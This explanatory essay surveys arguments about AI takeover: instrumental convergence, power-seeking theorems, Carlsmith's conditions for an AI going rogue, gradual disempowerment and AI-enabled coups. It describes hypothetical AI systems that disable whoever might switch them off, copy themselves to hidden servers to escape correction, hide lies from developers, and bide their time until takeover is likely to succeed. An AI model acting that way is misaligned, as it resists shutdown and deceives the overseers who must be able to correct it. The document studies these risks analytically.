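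Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough skill, access and permissions to cause a loss of control. It would then take only a catalyst to cause one. The catalyst could be misalignment or a malfunction, so a loss of control, unlike a takeover, doesn't always require a motive. They argue that most paths from such a state eventually lead to a loss of control, but their argument is theoretical and they don't put a probability on it.

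Even if they are wrong about where those paths lead, people in that state would depend on the system's goals and on it continuing to work. Fair Start Movement quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit on a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit considers the slave unfree because nothing protects him if the master changes.

### Two readings of "able to take over"

Suppose an AI system runs on a sealed computer, and that it would succeed in taking over if it had open access to the internet but would fail without it. Anna says the system is able to take over, because it would succeed with a connection. Ben says it isn't, because it has no connection and would fail if it tried tonight. They agree about all the facts. Anna is describing the system's capability in circumstances she has stated. Ben is judging it under its actual safeguards, so he counts opportunity as part of being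 "able", and he is denying that the system has ableness.

Both usages have precedents. Stix and colleagues define a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions with sufficient resources, even if realistic conditions are very different, which is close to Anna's usage. *Power to and power over* defines power by what people can do in actual conditions, as Ben does, and proposes dropping the word "ableness" because "power" already covers it.

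If someone now connects the computer to the internet, Ben's statement becomes false but Anna's stays true, though the system hasn't changed. A manager deciding whether to leave it running overnight needs Ben's answer, provided the seal will hold until morning. Anna's answer is needed to decide whether to build such a system or how much to spend on the seal, and to work out what could happen if a thief copied the system and ran it elsewhere.

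Anna couldn't turn her claim into Ben's however much detail she added about the circumstances, and Kittle explains why. He imagines a man who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song. The man has this narrow ability even when no music is playing. However narrowly one defines an ability, having it doesn't mean that the circumstances in the definition hold. For example, the claim that a system would get past a firewall with certain rules stays true after the company replaces its firewall, but the claim that it would get past whatever firewall the company has may become false, because that claim is partly about the company.

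Ben also has to decide how much of the world to treat as fixed. Suppose the system could get its connection only because one guard happens to sympathise with it and would open the door if asked. The political philosopher Brian Barry defined power as the probability of getting what one wants if one acts, allowing other people's preferences to vary. By that definition, the system has little power but a lot of luck. Someone assessing the danger should still count the guard's sympathy as an opportunity, because he would open the door.

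The choice of reading affects the arithmetic of a forecast too. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a planned system would succeed with open access, and a 10% chance that it will have such access if so. The chance that it will be able to take over in Ben's sense is then

0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%.

Ben's 4% already accounts for the safeguards, so a forecaster who multiplies it by another 10% for opportunity counts them twice and gets 0.4% instead of the correct 4%.

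## Motive: why a system able to take over might or might not try

A system with the skill and opportunity to take over would not try unless its goals led it to. The usual reason for expecting it to try is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for very many different goals. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to something else, as most people want a train ticket only because they want to get somewhere.

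### From paperclips to power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates this thesis from the further premises that turn it into a warning about catastrophe. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI agent has some goal in the world and is reasonably good at choosing means to it. The goal can be as harmless as making paperclips.
2. Some things help with almost any goal. The agent can't make paperclips after someone has shut it down, and it would make fewer if someone changed its goal. Money, computing power and information would help it make more. All of these are forms of power or ways of getting it.
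3. The agent therefore has some reason to gain power and keep it, whatever its goal happens to be.
4. Developers can't be very confident, before they release the agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and it is hard to check an agent's goals before it has a real chance to act on them.
5. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power would put humanity in danger. It might succeed in taking power from people, use that power for a goal that is terrible for them, or kill them so that they can't interfere.

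Tarsney partially defends the claim that power is useful in this way, but not the rest of the argument. He isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, because he finds it unclear whether AI agents will be hard to align.

### Does an AI need a wish to dominate?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people overestimate the danger because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence no more produces that drive, they write, than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The two seem linked to us because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win dominance. Zador and LeCun add that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

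Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't supply them, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They disagree with Bostrom about whether an AI could come to seek power without an instinct for it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them in a public debate about the article. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%, assuming nothing else can go wrong, so its best plan is to press it. The robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to reach this plan, so machines that lack them could still have a reason to harm people.

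LeCun replied that the robot would lose its reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards, and that people could correct the goal if they noticed a problem. Zador added that attacking humans would be risky for the robot because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have other ways to survive, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that safety researchers also want to prevent a machine that nobody can switch off.

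LeCun and Russell then disagreed about Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said that the company had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks some years earlier, which he saw as a normal case of people fixing a bad objective. Russell saw it as proof that a company will put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both of them, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. The example is less reassuring about a system that could stop people from correcting it.

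### Wanting something and robbing a bank for it

Russell's robot has only one goal, so it has no reason not to press the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

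Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they talk about instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

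Bostrom defines instrumental convergence by asserting Goal Realization and inferring Goal Pursuit from it. The argument for takeover needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is a much stronger claim. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He very much wants his salary every month, so he pursues money, but it doesn't follow that he would try to rule the world. He thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing even if they could do it.

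A defender of the argument can reply that an AI might lack these scruples because its training went wrong. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but notes that it can be minor, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh their loss of power. He finds the known failures, many of them in very simple agents, much milder than that. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests with them.

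Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions and morality too well to make such mistakes on a grand scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could carry the plan out. Thorstad himself treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions. Evidence about motivation has to come largely from how systems behave when they can act.

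Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to promote it. Even a system without scruples might therefore not try to take over. She contrasts a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes, with what she calls pseudo-agents, which push towards a goal less consistently. Perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

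Grace imagines a range of systems that differ in how far they go to keep a room at 68 degrees. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, and a better one might also open the windows. A system at the other end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to control the room's temperature. An AI that manages Walmart's profits could be somewhere in the middle. It would make plans and forecast business trends, but it wouldn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers built it to behave differently.

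Customers might prefer an AI like that. Grace notes that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow rules than staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she sees commercial reasons to build systems closer to maximisers, since they can take over high-level strategy from people. Humans are only pseudo-agents, and she considers them close enough to maximisers to be alarming. Her argument shows that a useful AI doesn't have to seek power, but it doesn't establish how close to maximisers companies will make their systems.

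### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to make the case for instrumental convergence more rigorous by proving theorems about it. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on which state it is in. In a simplified case, the agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and settle in whichever of nine other states has the highest reward. If ten different rewards are assigned to these ten states at random, the agent has a nine in ten chance of doing better by staying on, because shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in ten.

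Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the option that keeps more possibilities open as favour the one that keeps fewer. They conjecture that agents pursuing these rewards would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that this result falls far short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent might do both without disempowering anyone. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted it might use it to save the whales.

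He also doubts that we can learn much about behaviour by counting possible rewards. An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on those it would have if they were shuffled. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Three of these four options are immoral, but that doesn't make a moderately decent person likely to choose one of them. The count would matter if designers could easily have given the agent shuffled rewards by mistake, but that claim needs its own evidence.

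One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it might do something like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there rather than stay in the real world. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

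Tarsney tries to save what is right in the idea with a more general proof. In its simplest form, one path gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other path allows and something else besides. Suppose one path leads to outcome A, while a second path leaves a choice between A and B. If nobody knows anything about the agent's goals, it is as likely to prefer B as A. If it prefers B, it takes the second path. If it prefers A, the paths are equally good and it picks one at random. Leaving aside agents that like A and B equally, the chance that it takes the path with more power is

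1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

An agent that prefers B would even accept a small risk of something worse to get onto the second path. But Tarsney admits that real choices almost always open some possibilities and close others. In many of them neither path gives more power, and then we can't use the theory to predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals. He thinks the theory is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would leave very few possibilities closed, and this is the case that matters for takeover. But the 3/4 describes an agent with randomly chosen goals, while developers try to train particular goals into their systems. How much the result applies to those systems depends on how well the training works.

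### Carlsmith's three sets of conditions

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith accepts part of this criticism. He writes that people, himself included, have too often left instrumental convergence "amorphous", and he calls his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this. The report did discuss how penalties and restrictions can make power-seeking a bad choice, as with Bob the contractor. But Carlsmith now stresses that it is not enough to say an AI has some incentive to seek power, because it may have stronger reasons not to.

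He sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic ways its developers did not intend. One group, the agency prerequisites, concerns how the AI makes decisions. It must be able to make plans, its behaviour in the case at hand must come from its planning, and it must carry its plans through. It must also consider a rogue plan. Some of Grace's pseudo-agents would fail one or more of these conditions.

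An AI might overlook a rogue plan that it would have chosen if it had thought of it. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour but never thinks of doing it. He finds it worrying to rely on such an oversight, since people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent system kept overlooking such plans.

The motivation prerequisites are that the AI cares at least a little about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but may not have time. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI that can run a business or a scientific experiment, which requires planning towards real results. He is less sure about the time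 horizon, because many useful tasks are short.

An AI meets the incentive prerequisites if going rogue makes sense for it overall, given its options and everything it cares about. Thorstad can plan and has long-term uses for money, but he doesn't rob the bank because his incentives, including his scruples, weigh against it. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear that AI systems will meet these prerequisites by default.

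He analyses it by comparing the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. The rogue option can succeed or fail. Success brings a payout, which is the power the AI ends up with, but the AI also has to follow some path to get there. Four attitudes then determine whether it is worth trying:

- **Non-rogue satisfaction:** how good the best non-rogue option is for the AI.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the payout.
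- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction is how happy she is with her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million that she would have to spend on the run in another country. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion depends largely on how much she fears the police catching her.

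### An invented calculation

Invented numbers show how the four factors combine. Suppose that an AI values the payout from a takeover at 100 and that the path to it costs 20, so success is worth 80 overall. Failure is worth −50, and the best non-rogue option is worth 40. If *p* is the chance of success as the AI estimates it, an attempt makes sense only if

80p − 50(1 − p) > 40,

which means that *p* must be greater than 90/130, or about 0.69.

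At *p* = 0.5 an attempt is worth 15, which is less than 40, so the AI carries on with its work. At *p* = 0.9 an attempt is worth 67, so it tries to take over. Its goals are the same in both cases, but its chance of success, which depends on its capability and opportunity, has risen. The AI's good behaviour at *p* = 0.5 would therefore be weak evidence about how it would behave at *p* = 0.9.

Changing one number at a time shows what each factor does.

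| Change to the example | Chance of success needed for an attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| The non-rogue option is worth 60 instead of 40 | 0.85 |
| The payout is worth 80 instead of 100 | 0.82 |
| Failure is worth −150 instead of −50 | 0.83 |
| The path costs 70 instead of 20 | No chance is high enough |

Unlike the other changes, subtracting 70 for the AI's aversion to the path makes success itself worth only 30, less than the AI can get without going rogue. A strong enough inhibition can therefore prevent an attempt even when success is certain, which a worse penalty for failure can't do. Carlsmith also urges great care about making failure worse for the AI as a safety measure, for ethical and practical reasons.

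The sum assumes that an AI weighs its options this consistently and that its attitudes can be expressed as separate numbers. Carlsmith assumes only that AI systems give more weight to more likely results, not that they strictly calculate expected value. He concludes that safety doesn't have to depend on perfect goals or perfect restrictions. Societies prevent crime partly by making it hard and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects AI safety to need a similar mixture.

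### When takeover would be easy

Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk neglected these trade-offs because it concentrated on an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If such an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, its decision would be much simpler. It could ignore the small chance of failure, and its inhibitions would matter less because it could probably find a path that avoids whatever it is unwilling to do. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might mislead people in ways that don't count as lying under its own understanding of the rule.

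The only remaining condition is that the AI prefers the world after a takeover, even slightly, to its best alternative. Bostrom imagined an AI that was given the task of making a single paperclip and took over the world to be extra sure it had succeeded. Making one paperclip takes hardly any resources, but if a takeover has no downside for the AI, even a tiny gain in certainty is enough to justify one.

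Carlsmith thinks developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions might still block most of the paths to takeover at once, with rules against manipulation, hacking and anything else people wouldn't approve of, as well as a direct rule against taking over. He finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast, because people could use the somewhat weaker AI systems that already existed to improve security and watch the new one. But if those weaker systems worked together against people, they could take over easily themselves.

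### Trade instead of takeover

After Carlsmith set out an earlier version of this framework in 2024, one critic objected that a takeover could be easy and still be a bad choice for the AI. An AI that wants paperclips could work within the law, get very rich and buy them. If it compared a takeover with trade and compromise, it might find that taking over would leave it one paperclip worse off. In the invented example, an AI that could get 90 from lawful trade would not attempt a takeover even if success were certain, because success is worth only 80.

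The critic pointed out that almost nobody shares his exact values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. This is a fair point against the idea that different values alone lead to conflict. But Carlsmith had observed in his 2021 report that people live among others with roughly similar abilities, under laws and with moral scruples. He also wrote that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

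One reply to the critic was that an easy takeover already implies few downsides for the AI, so he was denying that takeover would be easy. He answered that he was comparing takeover with trade, and that even small downsides could outweigh what the AI would gain over a good compromise. He is right that whether takeover is easy and whether it is better for the AI than trade are separate questions. However, if the AI lost nothing by taking over, it could afterwards do whatever it would have done by trading, and more. His objection therefore requires some remaining downside, such as damage to the world the AI would inherit or the AI's own reluctance to harm people.

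Another participant thought the alternatives people could offer would be worth close to nothing to an AI with very different values. He doubted people could credibly promise to share the future with it. In the invented example, lowering the value of the non-rogue option from 40 to 0 reduces the required chance of success to about 0.38. He also expected an AI steered towards harmless plans to choose plans that looked harmless but gradually shifted power to itself.

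The critic had limited his argument to violent or unlawful takeover, and had conceded that it did not address a peaceful, lawful one in which people voluntarily hand over control to AI systems over time. A third participant objected that an AI might be able to take over without violence or breaking the law. The participant suggested that AI systems could spread an ideology that persuaded people to submit, or bribe politicians to legalise factories whose heat would eventually boil the oceans. The critic called the ocean example both violent and unlawful, and the participant answered that the AI systems could lobby legally instead of using bribes.

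## Actual disempowerment: what has to happen, and other ways it can happen

Suppose an AI system that runs electricity grids starts to seek power and copies itself to servers its developer doesn't know about. That is an attempt to disempower humanity. If the system then blacks out several countries to keep engineers away from its hardware, it has also done serious damage. The attempt has succeeded once governments can no longer overrule the system, and the disempowerment is permanent if people can never undo it. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much worse it makes humanity's long-term future.

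The attempt can end at any of these points. Engineers might restore the power within a week and delete every copy. People might live under the system's control for thirty years and then overthrow it. That would be terrible, but it would not be disempowerment, because the loss would not be permanent. A system could also succeed without doing much damage first. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services.

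Carlsmith covers the five events with three premises. The first is that AI systems will seek power in ways that together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. The second, which combines success with permanence, is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost everyone. The third is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

It is not obvious what would count as disempowering humanity. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that showing that AI systems might gain vast power does not establish that people would lose theirs. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. People suffer domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach also has power over her players, but she holds that power with their consent and for their benefit. People suffer incapacitation when they can no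 longer find food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build good lives. They suffer disenfranchisement when humans have no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People who lived well in a world run by AI systems would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative.

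### Why an attempt may fail

Carlsmith uses the term "correction" for people noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it. This might be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers.

A power-seeking system would face the defences that exist when it acts, which other AI systems may have helped to build. It might also have to compete with other misaligned systems. Some routes to power are hard to hide, since a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and scientific work often needs laboratories and staff. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system more capable than humans could do anything physically possible.

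If power-seeking is a real problem, he expects people to see failed attempts early. Weaker systems are worse at predicting whether people will catch them, so they are more likely to misbehave where they will be caught. These incidents, which he calls warning shots, could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws, sign treaties or ban certain systems. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States used less nuclear power than they might have, and people have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons.

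But Carlsmith thinks relying on warning shots would be too optimistic. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so warnings could become rarer even though the problem remains. Some developers might also carry on despite the warnings. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s, yet it was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it. That would give developers a stronger reason to act than most polluters have, at least once people notice a failure.

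People may also fail to notice that anything needs correcting, because a misaligned system could behave well for years until its chances of success improved, for example because other systems had thrown society into disorder.

Carlsmith describes a possibility between correction and defeat, which he calls strange to imagine, where people share power with a misaligned system. They might be unable to remove all its copies without shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that make fighting it too destructive. They could then keep part of their power by reaching a compromise with it or confining it to a limited domain. He doubts this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and continuing chances to get it.

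### Why Carlsmith argues separately that disempowerment is bad

Carlsmith treats the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a separate premise because someone could reject it. If the AI systems that took over had happy lives, or cared about some of the things people care about, the future might still be very valuable.

Carlsmith, like Bostrom, doubts the view of some optimists that intelligence brings good goals with it. He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents might converge on cooperation for strategic reasons, but he thinks it unwise to depend on that when the AI systems are much more powerful than people.

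An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, so whether an AI takeover counts as one also depends on how we measure that potential. If it is the best future still possible, a takeover might not destroy it, because the AI systems could create a wonderful future if they wanted to. Carlsmith compares this to the sense in which he could jump out of a window, though he won't. Measuring potential by how good the future is likely to be avoids this result, but then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would count as a catastrophe.

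Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, particularly if they are conscious and cooperative, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. Bales adds that it matters who loses power, since a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it.

### The exercise fallacy

The fact that no AI system has taken over does not show that none can. The philosopher Anthony Kenny and, after him, Peter Morriss called this kind of reasoning the exercise fallacy, the mistake of identifying a power with its use. The political theorist Steven Lukes calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*).

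Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, uses John Stuart Mill as an example. Victorian law gave Mill power over his wife, which he thought unjust and perhaps refused to use. He still had that power, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to, and he couldn't give it up without a change in the law.

Likewise, an AI system that has never taken over may lack the ability, the opportunity or the wish to do so. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) points out that people can trust the barriers around an AI system only if the system is unable to get past them. A year without an escape is therefore weak evidence that the barriers work if the system never tried to escape, and much better evidence if skilled testers spent the year trying to get past them and failed.

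The fallacy can also distort judgements about people's power. A board of directors that approves everything its AI recommends still has power if it could say no and have its decision carried out, even though it may look powerless. It has lost that power if nobody at the company could run the business any other way.

### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, AI systems work to undermine people's control over them, as in a takeover. In a passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions and stop supervising them, perhaps because the systems work too fast or because everyone trusts them. Bales mentions the possibility that widespread AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or influence it, even if no system aimed for that.

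AI systems might get their way without trying. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. Abizadeh argues that this is a form of power, whereas Brian Barry would call it luck. The disagreement doesn't matter much for human disempowerment, because people can lose power whether or not a machine gains it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes in detail how a passive loss of control might become permanent. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people, to the extent that they do, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these systems also need people in order to work. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody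 needs her work.

For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, wages would no longer be people's main source of money, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that insisted on human supervision might lose to one that didn't.

States have also needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. A state that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used AI to do its work would have less reason to listen to voters.

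Culture works similarly on this account. Ideologies that ruined their believers' communities tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need healthy human believers. The changes in the economy, the state and culture could also reinforce each other. For example, people might want the government to protect their jobs, while AI companies might use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion against such protection.

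Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over where resources go. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

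People can also lose power through the advice they take. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the range of outcomes a person can guarantee for herself shrinks before anyone contests a particular choice. For example, she might always choose freely among the three pensions an AI adviser shows her, but never see the plan that would have let her manage her own savings. The model does not cover cases where the adviser changes what she wants, in which she might have no complaint.

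The AI systems in these accounts need to be good at ordinary jobs, but they need neither the skill nor the motive to overpower humanity. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single system or event. Much of the remedy would then depend on how society uses AI and provides for people whose work it replaces.

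Machines have replaced workers before, and most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI might do the rest as well. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages during the first years of AI would not be reassuring, but the theory would also be hard to test early because its first stage looks like ordinary progress.

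*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people for half their work, the mechanism would probably stall. This is a good reason to doubt a confident forecast, but it weakens less the conditional claim that people would lose influence if AI became better than them at nearly everything.

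People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that gradual disempowerment weakens the governments and voters that would have to impose such rules. That reply is most convincing late in the process, because early on states still depend on their citizens, who could insist on taxes or part ownership of the machines. The disagreement is largely about whether citizens would act in time, and whether they could keep these gains once they had little else to bargain with.

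### People who use AI to seize power

AI could also help a small group take power from everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to overthrow a government have usually needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace soldiers with military robots that obey only him. An insider at an AI company might secretly train its systems to serve him but appear normal until he calls on them. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into their opponents' computers.

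In each case the motive is human. An obedient system may be more useful to a would-be dictator than one that would refuse unethical orders, so training AI to follow orders can reduce the danger of an AI takeover while increasing the danger of a coup. Secret loyalty is slightly harder to classify, because the system behaves as the insider intended but not as his colleagues intended. It still isn't an AI takeover in the usual sense, since the system serves a person who meant it to seize power for him.

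Whether a coup could disempower humanity as a whole is debatable. Bales writes that a group using AI to seize power would disempower all other humans, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense if even one dictator still shaped civilisation. The distinction would make little difference to the billions of people under that dictator. It is harder to establish that their disempowerment would be permanent. Dictators die and their successors may quarrel, but a regime that needed neither soldiers nor taxpayers would have less to fear from its subjects.

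### The point of no return

A takeover may become impossible to prevent years before anyone can see that it has happened. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to reduce the risk should care most about the point of no return, the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. For example, a researcher whose training will take ten years needs to know whether she will still be able to do anything useful when she finishes.

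In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In another, fairly weak AI systems are spreading through the economy and making so much money that politicians won't slow them down. In the third, an AI that is good only at persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

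Kokotajlo adds that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. The point of no return also depends on what people can do. A boat drifting towards a waterfall passes it sooner if the crew has only oars than if it has an engine. A date for the point of no return therefore means little unless one says whose influence is being lost and what means they have.

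In the case of the confined AI, the worried researchers may have lost their influence, but the other developers could still decide not to release their own version. Humanity as a whole has kept its power and is failing to use it, so calling this disempowerment would be another case of the exercise fallacy. Humanity is disempowered once people would fail even if they acted together, and that could still happen well before any machine openly governs them.

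In the table, "capability" means that an AI system would usually succeed if it tried to take over with open internet access. "Opportunity" means that it has this access and no safeguard would reliably stop it.

| Case | Capability | Opportunity | Motive | Actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled system wants power but runs on a sealed computer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A skilled system with open access prefers to carry on with its work | Yes | Yes | No | No |
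| A clumsy system with open access tries to take over, and people shut it down | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A skilled system with open access tries, but an engineer catches it by luck | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A system takes over, and people overthrow it thirty years later | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the loss was not permanent |
| A system takes over for good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A misaligned superhuman system is confined, but rivals will soon release another | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Not yet |
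| AI replaces people in nearly all work, and they can never regain their influence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| A few people use obedient AI to rule permanently | Not needed without human help | Its users provide it | Human | Yes for everyone else; disputed for humanity as a whole |

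## Carlsmith's six premises and whether they can be multiplied

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith joins claims about capability, opportunity, motive and outcome into a single argument and gives a probability for each step. The argument concerns what will happen by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. It has six premises, for which Thorstad supplies short names:

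1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways in actual use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
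4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than about $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost everyone.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad's restatement leaves out the conditions that tie each premise to the ones before it. This doesn't weaken his criticism of particular premises, but anyone multiplying the figures has to restore those conditions. For example, the 40% for disempowerment is the chance that power-seeking grows to that scale, given that it has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

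| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Chance that it and all earlier premises are true | Nearest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | Capability |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | None: it is about people |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | Motive, mixed with opportunity |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | Motive, once a system has acted on it |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | Actual disempowerment |
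| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None: it is about how bad the outcome is |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5% and asks readers to treat it as very tentative. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

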